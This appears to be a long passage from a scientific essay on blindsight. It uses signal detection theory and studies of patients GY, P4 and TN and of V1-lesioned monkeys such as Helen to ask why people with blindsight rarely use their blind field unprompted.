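Stoerig and Barth also asked GY to compare the two sides directly. He judged that a moving bar in his blind field looked like a faint moving texture in his good field, and he was about equally good at reporting the orientation and direction of each. He described movement on the blind side as "black on black" and "like a mouse under a blanket". This makes it hard to believe that he experiences nothing there, at least when something moves.

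### How caution prevents unprompted responses

In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured how cautious GY was about reporting a stimulus. In a yes–no task, where he said on each trial whether a stimulus had appeared, his criterion, $c$, was 1.87 (zero is neutral). In a two-interval task it was close to zero, as expected. Telling him to say yes if he saw the stimulus, and otherwise to guess whether one had been there, also brought his criterion close to zero.

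Azzopardi and Cowey noted that a criterion this high could produce the usual pattern of blindsight if the patient's sensitivity, $d'$, was about 1. Putting $d' = 1$ and $c = 1.87$ into the formulas for yes–no and two-interval tasks gives

$$H = \Phi(0.5 - 1.87) \approx 0.09, \qquad P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.76.$$

When a stimulus appears, he says 91 per cent of the time that there was none, but he uses the same signal to pick the right interval about three times in four.

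Outside the laboratory, nobody gives him two intervals to compare. Before he steps aside or turns his head, he has to ask himself whether something is there and answer yes. If he acts only after answering yes and keeps the same criterion, he will respond to fewer than one object in ten. An observer would say that he never uses his blind field unless prompted, even though the signal was available to him every time.

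Where objects are rare, as in the street, some caution is sensible, and the theory gives the right amount. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, and something is present on a share $q$ of occasions, the criterion that minimises errors is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right).$$

In an experiment where a stimulus appears half the time, the best criterion is zero, so a criterion of 1.87 is far too strict. But with $d' = 1$, 1.87 is the best criterion for a place where something appears on about 13 per cent of occasions, and at 5 per cent the best criterion rises to 2.94. A patient who uses his everyday criterion in the laboratory will therefore appear blind there.

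With lamp-posts, though, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because walking into one hurts and a needless glance does almost no harm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best criterion at 5 per cent falls to about 0.64. The patient would then respond to 44 per cent of the objects and glance unnecessarily on 13 per cent of the other occasions. So a patient who knew these figures and cared about collisions should use his blind field fairly often. If he still doesn't, either he doesn't know how informative his impressions are, or caution isn't the whole explanation.

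### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that people with blindsight consciously see whatever they can deliberately respond to, but that what they see is so poor and strange that they decline to call it seeing. John Campion and his colleagues made a similar proposal in 1983, and most researchers rejected it.

Phillips first argues that this explanation assumes less than the usual account of blindsight. Everyone already accepts that people have conscious visual signals and apply a standard when reporting them. The usual account adds a second, unconscious signal that also guides voluntary choices. Phillips thinks researchers should add this second signal only if the conscious one can't explain the results.

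Phillips also argues that if losing V1 abolished visual experience, as the usual account holds, a new instruction or a longer list of answers shouldn't lead patients to report it. Reported awareness also tends to rise and fall with accuracy. Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche found this in 1998 when GY judged directions of movement in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported awareness and did well or reported none and performed at chance, but in a cluster of blocks he reported no awareness and still beat chance. Phillips, following a suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey, thinks GY may have become bored or tired and stopped reporting faint impressions. That is possible, but someone who believes in unconscious vision would also expect such blocks.

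One objection is that blindsight patients can be equally accurate on both sides but report awareness on only one. Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't imply similar experiences. Two drivers can both tell that a traffic light means stop, though one is colour-blind and goes by the lamp's position while the other goes by its colour. Likewise, GY might detect a stimulus on his blind side from something so unlike ordinary sight that he applies a much stricter standard before reporting awareness of it.

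Experiments by Iona Alexander and Cowey (2010) suggest what that something is. They asked GY and another patient, MS, to say which quarter of the visual field contained a patch. Some patches had sharp edges and others faded into the background. MS did well with the sharp-edged patches but fell to chance with the blurred ones. GY did worse with the blurred patches but stayed above chance. In a later test, he also fell to chance with blurred red and green patches if they appeared slowly or did not disappear.

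GY seemed able to tell colours apart, but this too depended on sudden changes. He distinguished red from blue on 92 per cent of trials when the patch appeared while he was looking, but on 48 per cent when he kept his eyes closed until it had appeared. Alexander and Cowey concluded that blindsight detects only events that stand out more or less strongly. On this view, GY could tell red from green without seeing either colour, because red gave him a stronger feeling that something had happened.

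If that is right, blindsight is least useful for stationary objects, which are what patients most often have to deal with. A chair produces no visual event until the patient moves his eyes or walks past it, and then every other edge in the room moves across his retina too. He is much more likely to use blindsight unprompted when a cyclist comes from his blind side.

Phillips adds that GY has reasons not to say he sees. He has considered himself blind on the right since childhood, he reads the papers about himself, and much of his scientific importance depends on his not seeing. GY need not be dishonest, because "I see nothing" is a natural way to describe an experience with no colour, shape or object in it.

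Phillips also doubts that acting spontaneously is a sign of consciousness at all, since people consciously hear a computer fan all day and do nothing about it. This is a fair point about unimportant noises, but it applies less well to lamp-posts. People may ignore a fan because they know what it is and don't care, whereas the patients supposedly fail to act even when they would benefit.

### Still stimuli and the case for unconscious vision

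Azzopardi and Cowey also found the strongest evidence that the patient isn't merely cautious about saying yes. Changing the criterion alters how often someone says yes, but it should leave $d'$ the same. With moving stimuli, GY's sensitivity in the yes–no task matched that in the two-interval task, as Phillips would predict. With still stimuli, he was more sensitive in the two-interval task, even after the usual correction for having two intervals. Healthy volunteers showed no such difference. GY therefore seemed to use information in forced choices that he couldn't use to decide whether anything was there.

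Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same pattern in two macaques with V1 damage on one side. The monkeys, which answered with eye movements, were more sensitive when choosing a location than when indicating whether a target was present. This difference did not appear with faint stimuli in their normal field. The finding makes it less likely that GY's result comes from his beliefs about himself or his wish to please experimenters.

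A gap of this kind would matter more for unprompted use than caution would. A patient at home faces a yes–no task. If he has the better signal only when somebody makes him choose between alternatives, lowering his standard will produce many more false alarms and few useful responses.

In 2001, Azzopardi and Cowey proposed an explanation that needs only one signal. The formula for $d'$ assumes that the person keeps the same criterion from trial to trial. If the criterion instead varies around its average with standard deviation $s$, the yes–no task gives a lower apparent sensitivity,

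$$d'_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+s^{2}}}.$$

The two-interval task avoids this problem because the person only compares two impressions. To make a true $d'$ of 1 look like 0.5, $s$ would have to be about 1.7, almost as large as GY's average criterion. That is a lot of variation, but GY's answers depended on his previous ones in a way that suggests an unstable criterion.

Phillips suggests that GY's standard is unstable because he has so little experience to base it on. People learn from years of practice how strong an impression of a tilted picture has to be before it counts as tilted. GY relies on his good field and so never learns this for still objects on the blind side. His poor standard then keeps him from using the blind field, so the standard never improves. This explanation could be tested by giving GY extended practice at yes–no detection, with feedback, which should steady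 his standard and close the gap. If the gap remains, the single-signal explanation becomes harder to defend.

Yoshi Ko and Hakwan Lau (2012) traced the problem to the injury itself. Suppose that before the injury a typical signal lies six standard deviations above the background noise, and the brain puts its boundary halfway, at three. If the injury reduces the signal to one and the boundary stays where it was, $c$ becomes 2.5 and the person says yes to only about 2 per cent of signals. Ko and Lau also simulated a simple rule for relearning the boundary. After a gradual loss of sensitivity it settled at a sensible value, but after a sudden loss it kept jumping about, which would produce the gap with still stimuli. (Phillips suspects that the simulation owes much of this result to how it handles cases where the boundary becomes infinite.)

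Ko and Lau's model leaves open whether signals below the boundary are conscious, because the same value of $c$ could be either the standard a person applies when describing his experience or the level a signal must reach before he has any experience. Phillips considers the model compatible with his own view, although Lau believes that blindsight involves unconscious processing. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience.

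Phillips discusses this second reading, on which the brain has a perceptual criterion as well as a criterion for responding. He rejects it partly because it adds another process, and partly because instructions, answer options and motivation all change what patients report. These factors seem more likely to affect reporting than perception. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because telling patients to notice any sensation at all may direct their attention to the blind field, and attention can change what a person experiences.

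*The nature of blindsight*, a review, still presents degraded vision and unconscious vision as rival models. But the dispute matters less than it seems for explaining why patients rarely act unprompted, because a boundary that is too high will prevent unprompted action whether the signals below it are faintly conscious or unconscious. A lack of unprompted action therefore doesn't show that the patient lacks awareness, or that awareness is what makes such action possible.

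### Reading awareness from the eyes

Since both sides rely on what patients say, a measure that doesn't require a report would be useful. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements in eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. Patterned figures appeared for three seconds in either the good or the blind field. The participants pressed a key for red figures and ignored the others. After each block, they described anything they had seen or sensed.

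Four patients reported awareness in the blind field on more than 10 per cent of trials, and four reported it less often. The researchers trained a computer to tell from the eye measures whether a figure had appeared. With the figures that needed no response, it did better for the first group than for the second, but in the blind field it didn't reliably beat chance for either. With the red figures, the groups didn't differ. The eye measures therefore can't yet serve as a test for hidden awareness.

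A 63-year-old man called P4 pressed the key for every red figure in his good field and for none in his blind field. But his eyes responded to figures in the blind field, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes had a feeling of movement or vibration there, but he had assumed these feelings were random and had nothing to do with the figures.

The researchers then asked him to press a key whenever he had such a feeling, whether or not he thought a figure had caused it. He responded to 54 per cent of the red figures in his blind field and never when no figure was there. He also chose correctly between two orientations on 34 of those 54 trials. When they told him the results, he was surprised and said he hadn't known he could "see" in his blind field.

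P4's feelings were reliable conscious evidence that a figure was present, but he had left them out because he didn't know what they meant. Ordinary caution doesn't describe him very well, because someone who simply lowers a strict criterion will usually make more false alarms as well as more correct responses, and P4 made no false alarms. Kronemer and colleagues suggest that other patients may ignore such feelings in daily life because they don't understand them either.

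P4 is also the kind of patient who might start using his blind field after learning about it, because his feelings can signal when to respond, which a score sheet can't do. He would still have to notice those feelings while busy with something else. His injury also affected only part of V1 on the left, so he may have more remaining visual function than GY or SL.

Results from another patient, P5, suggest the opposite. Her blinks and small eye movements responded to figures in the blind field much as they did in the good field, but she reported awareness only about a dozen times. She may have processed the figures unconsciously, or she may have had experiences that she, like P4, didn't connect with them. Nobody gave her P4's adapted task, which could have helped to decide between these explanations.

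### What each side predicts

Both sides expect patients to make little use of their blind fields in ordinary life, so more anecdotes about patients overlooking a glass of water won't settle the dispute. They disagree about what a patient will do when there is a good reason to respond.

If blindsight is faint conscious sight and patients apply a strict criterion for responding, then anything that relaxes the criterion should produce unprompted responses. If a patient with $d' = 1$ learns that missing an object will cost him money, and his criterion falls from 1.87 to 0.5, he should respond to 50 per cent of objects instead of 9 per cent, and his false alarms should rise from about 1 to 16 per cent. When he responds correctly, he should report at least a glimpse on a graded scale. He should also respond more often to things that move or appear suddenly than to still ones.

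If the information is unconscious and people need awareness to act for their own purposes, higher stakes shouldn't help in this way. The patient might respond more often, but about equally often whether or not anything was there. He should still do well when forced to choose between two answers. The clearest test would use still stimuli, because GY's results with moving ones already suggest that the same signal is used in both tasks.

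Researchers have tested part of the first prediction. Changing the instructions increased reports of awareness in GY, EY and P4, and Stoerig's patients detected stimuli without a warning cue. But in each case somebody had asked the patient to respond, so the prediction about unprompted use remains untested in these patients. To test it, experimenters could give a patient an absorbing task in his good field and let objects appear on the blind side at long, irregular intervals. They would tell him beforehand the penalty for missing an object, then never ask him about the objects.

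## The monkey Helen and later monkeys: visual behaviour that nobody asked for

Experimenters can't tell a monkey to guess, so to test whether a monkey without V1 can still use its eyes, they reward it for doing so, usually with food or juice, and watch what it does. A monkey also hasn't been told that it is blind, so a diagnosis can't influence how it behaves. But rewards and months of training may prompt a monkey much as an instruction prompts a person, so each experiment has to be checked for how much prompting they provided.

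### Helen and the pieces of apple

Helen was a rhesus monkey in Weiskrantz's laboratory in Cambridge. In the 1960s he removed almost all of V1 on both sides of her brain. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls that she seemed completely blind when he met her a year later, as Weiskrantz's doctoral student. But the operation had left her superior colliculus intact, and frogs see with the corresponding part of the midbrain, the optic tectum. While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey played with her and gave her a treat whenever she tried to respond to him by sight. Within a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and within a week she was reaching to touch a small flashing light.

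Weiskrantz and Humphrey published their first report on Helen in 1967. According to *A little history goes a long way toward understanding*, the report described her blinking, reaching and pupil responses.

For about a year, Helen had apparently made no use of her remaining vision. Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, describes it as a capacity she had kept but did not at first express. She could probably have reached for food before anyone gave her a reason to, because a few hours is very little time for a brain to reorganise itself. The timing comes from a recollection more than fifty years old, though, and the article that reports it also puts DB's operation on the wrong side of his brain.

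Some of Helen's recovery may also have happened during that first year. *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* describes three macaques that lost V1 on one side. Just after surgery they were clearly worse at looking towards targets in the affected visual field, but about six months later they succeeded on more than 80 per cent of trials.

Humphrey's apple replaced two parts of a prompt. By holding it out he chose the moment, much as the surgeon did when he held out a hand to DB. The chance of food also gave Helen a reason to act on a very weak impression. Suppose that the food is worth $B$ to her and a wasted reach costs her $C$. If she thinks that food is there with probability $p$, reaching is worthwhile whenever

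$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the food is worth twenty times the effort, a monkey should reach for it even when she is only 5 per cent sure it is there. Telling a patient to guess has the same effect.

Helen also needed her residual vision more than most patients need theirs, because she had lost V1 on both sides and had no intact half-field to use instead.

### What Helen did unasked

Humphrey continued to play with Helen and take her on outings for years. Seven years after the first sessions, she could run around a complex arena, avoid the obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. Nobody pointed out the obstacles or signalled when to look for a peanut. Helen was using her vision on her own initiative, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that an animal without V1 uses its vision only when prompted. It counts against the same claim about blindsight patients only if Helen, like them,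 was unaware of what she responded to.

Humphrey concluded that Helen had kept ambient vision, which tells an animal where things are around it, but had permanently lost focal vision, which tells it what they are. After years of experience she showed no sign of recognising a carrot, another monkey or Humphrey himself, and she couldn't tell a circle from a triangle. Film of her reaching for food shows a similar limitation. Her hand went quickly to the right place, but with the fingers extended, and she shaped her grip only after touching the food.

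Yet she picked up peanuts. Presumably she didn't need to recognise them by sight, because any small thing that stood out from the floor was worth picking up, and she could then identify it with her fingers and mouth. The arena therefore narrowed the possibilities, somewhat as a list of possible answers does in a test, since most of what she came across was either an obstacle or food. The thirsty patient in Marcel's example has a harder problem, because few things on a table are worth grabbing before you know what they are.

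Humphrey suspected that Helen doubted whether she could see. When she was upset or frightened, she lost her confidence and stumbled about as if she were blind again. Fear may have distracted her or made her less willing to trust weak impressions. She sometimes failed to use an ability that she had used freely for years, so a patient's failure to use his blind field on one occasion is poor evidence that he can't.

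### Whether Helen still had some ordinary sight

The philosopher Ned Block discussed Helen because he wanted to know whether anyone resembles his imagined "superblindsight" patient, who prompts himself. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he doubted that Helen did and thought she might simply have been seeing. The surgery had left some of her visual cortex, and she showed her unprompted vision in natural settings, where nobody controlled which part of her retina an image fell on. Humphrey replied in *Blocking out the distinction between sensation and perception* (1995), a commentary printed with Block's article.

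The remaining piece of cortex was tiny and may not have worked at all. Humphrey replied that if it did work, it gave her a small patch of vision at the far upper right of her right eye's visual field. But Helen always looked straight at things, which put their images on the part of the retina whose cortex she had lost. This is a good answer, because a monkey that relied on such a patch should have learned to point it at things.

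Humphrey's answer doesn't completely settle the matter, because Helen had to detect an object before she could look straight at it. As her eyes and head moved, the patch could have swept across an obstacle, letting her see where to turn. That seems an unlikely way to run through an arena, and especially to find peanuts on the floor, but only a test that tracked her gaze and kept objects out of the patch could rule it out. Unlike Humphrey, later experimenters had this control, because they tracked their monkeys' gaze and knew which part of V1 was missing.

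Block also suggested that Helen may have had conscious sensations when light reached her eyes, perhaps of sound, because she appeared to confuse brief tones with visual stimuli. He took this from a 1992 paper by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig, who cited unpublished work by Humphrey. Humphrey said they had misunderstood him. After learning to reach for a light, Helen also tried to reach for a sound, and he concluded that she noticed both events but had no sensation of the light.

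Her behaviour fits both readings, and also a third. An animal that has earned food by reaching when a light comes on may try reaching when anything sudden happens, even if lights and sounds seem completely different to it. One could test this by giving a monkey with normal sight the same training. If it also reaches for the first few tones, we can't infer anything about what Helen experienced from her mistake.

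### Monkeys that class lights as blanks

Helen's behaviour doesn't show whether she was aware of what she responded to. In 1995, Cowey and Stoerig tried to get something closer to a report from macaques that had lost V1 on one side. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks they used.

In the first task, the monkeys pressed a square in the middle of a touch screen, and a light flashed in one of the four corners. Touching that corner earned a reward. The monkeys chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the light appeared on the damaged side.

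The second task was the same except that on some trials no light appeared, and the monkey then had to touch a large white square, which stayed on the screen in its good field. Monkeys with normal vision did this correctly. So did the monkeys with V1 damage when the light was on their good side, but when it flashed on the damaged side, they touched the white square.

Cowey and Stoerig took this as evidence that the monkeys had no visual experience on that side. A patient with blindsight points to a light correctly but says he saw nothing. The monkey similarly touches the light correctly in one task, but in the other gives the response it learned for trials with no light. Since it learned that response with normal vision available, it seems to classify a light on its damaged side as an empty screen.

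The parallel with patients is incomplete because a patient can both guess about a light and report whether they saw it. Weiskrantz had patients make a forced choice and then press a "commentary key" to indicate whether they had seen anything. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys gave only one response per trial, and the two kinds of response came from different tasks. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* calls the lack of verbal reports a central difficulty for this research, since a monkey cannot deny seeing what it responds to.

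### Other reasons to touch the white square

Mole and Kelly (2006) argued that the monkeys might have seen the lights in the first task and missed them in the second. The first rule, "touch what flashes", is easier to remember than the second, "touch what flashes, but touch the white square if nothing does", and people with more to keep in mind tend to notice less at the edge of their attention. In the earliest experiments, the white square and most of the lights were on the good side, which would have drawn attention there. Cowey and Stoerig later spread the lights more evenly, but the second rule remained harder.

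Allen-Hermanson accepts that the original tests therefore can't establish blindsight, but he doubts the alternative, partly because damage to V1 is unlikely to impair working memory. Yoshida and Isa provide better evidence against it. They used identical stimuli in forced-choice and yes–no tasks, and found a gap in performance between the tasks only on the damaged side. If a harder rule made monkeys miss weak stimuli, they should also have missed faint ones on the good side. Mole and Kelly could still reply that seeing with damaged vision takes more attention than seeing faint stimuli with normal vision.

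The white square also changed the monkeys' best strategy. In the first task, there was always a light, so a monkey that saw nothing on its good side could rule out two corners and choose between the other two. By the formula for two-alternative choices, being right 90 per cent of the time then requires a sensitivity, $d'$, of about 1.8. In the second task, touching a corner meant giving up the reward for a correct "blank", so a monkey should have touched one only if a light there was more likely than an empty screen.

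That would make a monkey cautious where lights on the damaged side were rare. Suppose such a light appeared on one in twenty of the trials with nothing on the good side. With $d' = 1.8$, the criterion that earns the most reward is about 1.6, and the monkey would touch roughly 24 per cent of the lights. With GY's criterion of 1.87, it would touch about 17 per cent. But Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021), in *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, describe the performance of Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys as near zero. Sensible caution could therefore explain much of the result but probably not all of it, unless lights on that side were much rarer than one in twenty.

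There is another reason to doubt that touching the white square means "I see nothing". The monkeys had learned on their good side what a light looks like. If a flash on the damaged side produced only a vague feeling, like the "finger pointing through the screen" that DB described, a monkey might touch the white square because the feeling was nothing like seeing a light. It would be choosing the closer of two categories, as SL may have had to when she could answer only "perceived" or "guessed".

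The second task is informative about prompting, whatever the monkeys experienced. Allen-Hermanson is puzzled that they didn't use their blindsight there, since they had already shown that they could touch the light and would still have earned a reward for it. He conjectures that trying and failing to see consciously somehow suppresses blindsight. A simpler explanation is that the monkeys declined to guess because the white square let them, like the "neither" button that DB never had. The prospect of a reward was enough to make them use the damaged field when every available answer was a guess about where the light was, but not when they could earn the same reward by treating the screen as blank.

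### Looking around and remembering

In 2012, Masatoshi Yoshida, Tadashi Isa and their colleagues showed natural scenes to monkeys with V1 damage on one side. They gave the monkeys no task and recorded where they looked. They compared the monkeys' gaze with a saliency map, a computer model that scores each part of a scene by how much it stands out from its surroundings. The monkeys didn't look around normally, but things that stood out in the affected half of their visual field still attracted their eyes. Brightness, colour and movement all contributed, while the slant of edges contributed almost nothing.

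During free viewing, nobody tells the animal when to look, limits it to a few responses or rewards it for looking at a particular place. Earlier training may still have mattered. *Protocol for making an animal model of "blindsight" in macaque monkeys* (Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure in this line of research, in which monkeys practise a visual task before the operation and again afterwards. An animal that has often earned juice by looking at things in the affected part of its visual field may keep doing so out of habit.

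Esposito, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Selective Attention*, explain how such a habit could form. The superior colliculus is connected in loops with the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help turn rewarded actions into routines. Neurons in these loops keep a long-term record of which visual stimuli have brought rewards, and they can automatically shift attention towards those stimuli, even when the stimuli are inconspicuous or irrelevant to the current task. To find out how much the monkeys' looking depended on past rewards, researchers would have to test animals that had never been rewarded for looking at the damaged side.

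A glance also requires very little of an animal. Markandeya (2012), in *What Blind Monkeys Might ‘See’*, reports that patients' attention, too, follows stimuli in the blind field without their awareness. If their eyes follow as well, patients may use their blind fields many times a day, because a glance they can't explain would bring the object into the good field, where they can see it normally. Neither the patient nor anyone watching would have a reason to mention blindsight. But this would be self-initiated use only in a weak sense, since the patient would have had no goal in looking.

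Memory is better evidence that an animal can use the information. In 2011, Kana Takaura, Yoshida and Isa tested monkeys on eye movements to remembered targets. In this task, a light flashes briefly while the monkey looks at a central point. The monkey must keep looking there until the point disappears, then move its eyes to where the light was. Monkeys with V1 damage could do this for lights on the affected side of their vision, so they must have stored the location and held back the movement that the flash would normally trigger.

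The monkeys had learned from juice rewards what kind of response to make, and the disappearing point signalled when to make it, so they had to supply only the location. Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017), in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, found that monkeys also looked at targets on the affected side more successfully after an informative cue about the target, which fits GY's ability to use cues about where to attend. Neither result shows that a monkey would store a location for a purpose of its own, such as returning to a piece of fruit later.

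### Finding a place that nothing marks

Kato and colleagues gave two monkeys a task in which a signal in the damaged visual field was useful but nobody asked for a response to it. Each monkey had lost most of V1 on one side. The monkeys searched a blank screen by eye for a hidden area between 8 and 15 degrees across. If a monkey's gaze rested in the area for 30 milliseconds, a bright rectangle appeared at the edge of the screen, in either the good or the damaged field. If it kept looking at the area for another 200 milliseconds, it got a drop of juice two seconds later. The search began from a different point on each trial, so the monkey couldn't succeed by repeating one eye movement.

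With the rectangle in the good field, the monkeys became reliably faster at finding the area in all 20 sessions that the researchers analysed. With the rectangle in the damaged field, they did so in 12 out of 15. (The difficulty of the two conditions wasn't matched, so this doesn't show that they learned less well from the damaged side.)

In some blocks of trials, the researchers left out the rectangle but still gave juice for looking at the right place, and the monkeys didn't learn where it was. When the rectangle returned, even on the damaged side, they did. The rectangle appeared almost as soon as they found the place, but their eyes could have moved several times before the juice arrived.

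The experimenters still gave the monkeys a good deal of help. A fixation point disappeared when it was time to start searching. In earlier sessions with large, easy areas, the monkeys had learned that there was something to find and that the rectangle meant juice. But nobody suggested where to look, and the monkeys never had to choose between "rectangle" and "no rectangle". Of the experiments on monkeys with V1 damage, this one probably comes closest to everyday use, in which an animal finds something it wants with the help of a signal it may not be aware of.

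The learning may not have involved planning, however. The monkeys often kept approaching the area from the same direction, even when they started from different places and could have gone straight to it. The rectangle seems to have strengthened whatever eye movement came just before it appeared, including the unnecessary parts. Kato and colleagues suggest that the signal travelled from the retina through the superior colliculus to cells in the midbrain that release dopamine, which then strengthened the movement. An animal could learn this way without working out where the area was. But the monkeys developed the same habit when the rectangle was in the good field, where they could presumably see it, so the habit doesn't indicate that they were unaware of the rectangle.

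The monkeys' behaviour while waiting for the juice is more suggestive. They stopped searching and looked elsewhere after a rectangle appeared in the good field, but after one appeared in the damaged field they kept searching in and around the hidden area, although they had already found it. Kato and colleagues infer that the monkeys were either unaware of the rectangle in the damaged field or unsure that it had appeared.

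Very slight doubt would be enough to produce this behaviour. Once a monkey had looked at the area for long enough, the juice was on its way, and searching further had almost no downside. A bright rectangle in the good field may also have pulled the monkey's gaze away from the hidden area, which would look like a decision to stop. In the sessions with the rectangle on the damaged side, the researchers never put the hidden area in the opposite half of the screen, so a similar pull would have moved the gaze a shorter distance.

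If the inference is right, the same signal improved the monkeys' later searches, but they could not tell from it that the current search was over. Kato and colleagues think human patients might be able to do the task. A patient could then say whether he had noticed the rectangle, and whether he knew where the hidden area was or merely found his eyes going there.

GY might need a lot of practice first. The two monkeys began the experiment about four and eight years after their operations and had already taken part in several others, in which they earned juice by finding things with their eyes. GY has been a research subject for even longer, but he has spent most of that time answering questions about his blind field and has had little to gain from searching it for something he wanted.

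## Patient TN and others: avoiding and grasping objects they report not seeing

TN is the nearest human counterpart to Helen. Two strokes left him blind across his whole visual field, so he can't compensate by turning his head, and he has much more to gain from blindsight than DB or GY. In 2008 he walked down a cluttered corridor without touching anything in it. He seemed to be using blindsight without being prompted, but clinicians who examined him in later years describe him walking with a cane and finding the food on his plate with his fingers.

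### TN's strokes and his remaining vision

TN had been a doctor with the World Health Organization, according to Shaw's (2008) health column *And Out Of Their Gloom And Darkness The Eyes Of The Blind*. He was 52 when a stroke destroyed his left visual cortex. *Neural correlates of body and face perception* reports that a second stroke destroyed his right visual cortex 36 days later.

Hervais-Adelman, Legrand and colleagues (2015), in *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, describe a test that covered a large central part of TN's visual field. Small white circles, some flickering and some still, appeared at 64 places on a screen, and he reported none of them. But he sometimes says he "feels" something move. When an examiner asked him to attend to a finger and say when it moved, he often reported a movement before the finger moved, and at other times he missed the movement completely.

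TN did better when the experimenters told him when to answer. They showed him 192 one-second clips of 13 dots, which moved in half the clips and stayed still in the other half. A beep marked the start and end of each clip, and then the examiner asked for his answer. He was right on 121 clips, or 63 per cent, which is reliably above chance. The dots also differed from the finger, so the beeps may not explain the whole improvement.

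Hervais-Adelman and colleagues report his sensitivity in this test as a $d'$ of 1.43 with a neutral criterion, but that doesn't fit his score of 63 per cent correct. With $c = 0$ and equal numbers of moving and still clips, the proportion correct is $\Phi(d'/2)$, so a $d'$ of 1.43 would give 76 per cent, and 63 per cent implies a $d'$ of only about 0.66.

A wastepaper basket in the path of a walking man is a much stronger stimulus than 13 dots on a screen, which may explain how TN could get through a cluttered corridor when the signal from the dots was so weak. National Geographic's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness* reports that he could also tell two positions of a rod apart if they differed by about 25 degrees. His ability therefore depends a good deal on the task.

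### What TN knew about the corridor

Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported the walk in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), with a video. They placed boxes, a camera tripod, a bin, a stack of paper and other small things along a corridor. Discover's *Blind man navigates an obstacle course using only blindsight* quotes a description of TN with his head down and his hands loose at his sides, twisting his body to pass between the tripod and the bin. According to Shaw, when TN was asked afterwards why he hadn't walked in a straight line, he replied, "I didn't?"

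What TN expected matters a great deal. If the researchers told him there were obstacles, he had a reason to look out for them and a good idea of what might be there. If he thought the corridor was empty, he had no reason to go around anything, so his vision must have guided the detours without any decision on his part.

De Gelder writes in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* that TN had no idea the obstacles were there. Shaw writes that de Gelder just told him to start walking and didn't mention the obstacles. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, the researchers told him that the corridor was empty. But The New York Times' *Blind, Yet Seeing* (2008) reports that TN at first refused, because he could see nothing and had no interest in navigating an obstacle course for science, which suggests he knew there would be obstacles.

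De Gelder's version is probably right, because she was there. The newspaper may have used "obstacle course" to describe the experiment to its readers, regardless of what TN had heard. All the accounts that mention his mood describe him as unwilling. Scientific American's *Blindsight* says that the researchers asked him to walk without his cane and had to persuade him, and de Gelder recalled that he was nervous and said he couldn't do it because he was blind.

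TN seems to have walked the course at least twice, although most accounts describe a single walk. The Washington Post, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Beatrice de Gelder*, reported that he turned round and did it again, and National Geographic mentions applause "the first time he completed the course". If the applause came between the walks, he began the second knowing he had just done something remarkable, so only the first can show what he does when he expects nothing.

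Two walks are enough to rule out luck but not to show that TN avoids obstacles reliably. Suppose there were six obstacles and each blocked half the width of the corridor. A man who walked without regard to them would miss all six about one time in 64, and would do so on both walks about one time in 4,000. But a man who hits 22 per cent of obstacles would still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing twelve in a row, so by the usual statistical standard two perfect walks don't rule out a collision rate of roughly one in five.

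### Echoes, an escort and things that get closer

TN had been blind for about five years, so he might have learned to find his way by listening to echoes, as some blind people do. De Gelder rejected this explanation because echoes are a poor guide to small objects, which TN had avoided precisely. Her argument is stronger for a stack of paper on the floor than for a large box. Repeating the walk in the dark would be a more direct test, because echoes don't depend on light.

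TN had no guide, but Weiskrantz walked right behind him in case he fell. Weiskrantz could see the obstacles and may have slowed down or held his breath as TN approached one, which TN could have heard. This might have warned TN that something was near, but it would hardly have helped him choose which side to pass on, let alone how to twist his body between a tripod and a bin. The escort is therefore a minor concern, though using an escort who didn't know the layout and watched only TN's back would have removed it.

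If TN was using his eyes, he may have relied on the way an object's image grows as one walks towards it. Hervais-Adelman and colleagues scanned his brain while he looked at patterns of dots that expanded, shrank, rotated or stayed still. Expanding patterns produced more activity than shrinking ones in motion-sensitive areas of both temporal lobes and in parts of the parietal lobes. There was no activity close to the damaged V1, and TN couldn't describe what he had been shown.

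These patterns expanded far faster than anything in the corridor. The slowest grew by 5 per cent per frame at 30 frames a second, so it more than quadrupled in size in one second. A man walking at one metre a second towards a box three metres away sees it grow by only half in the next second. The scans show that signals about approaching objects can reach TN's cortex without V1, but we can only guess whether he used them on a slow walk.

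### TN's life outside the laboratory

Hervais-Adelman and colleagues tested TN ten years after he lost his sight and saw nothing to suggest "the spontaneous use of vision to guide his actions". He still walked with a cane, or with a hand on the shoulder of his wife or a friend. *Neural correlates of body and face perception*, which reports tests done seven and a half years after the strokes, likewise describes him as using a stick to find obstacles and needing another person to guide him.

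But Alan Pegna, who had studied TN before the corridor experiment and is one of Hervais-Adelman's co-authors, gave a different impression in 2008. Shaw quotes him as saying that an obstacle course wasn't part of the plan for TN's visit to the laboratory. The researchers added it because "we noticed he seemed to be avoiding objects in his path". If that is accurate, TN had been using his blindsight before anyone thought of testing it. (De Gelder says that Helen inspired the experiment, which could be true as well.)

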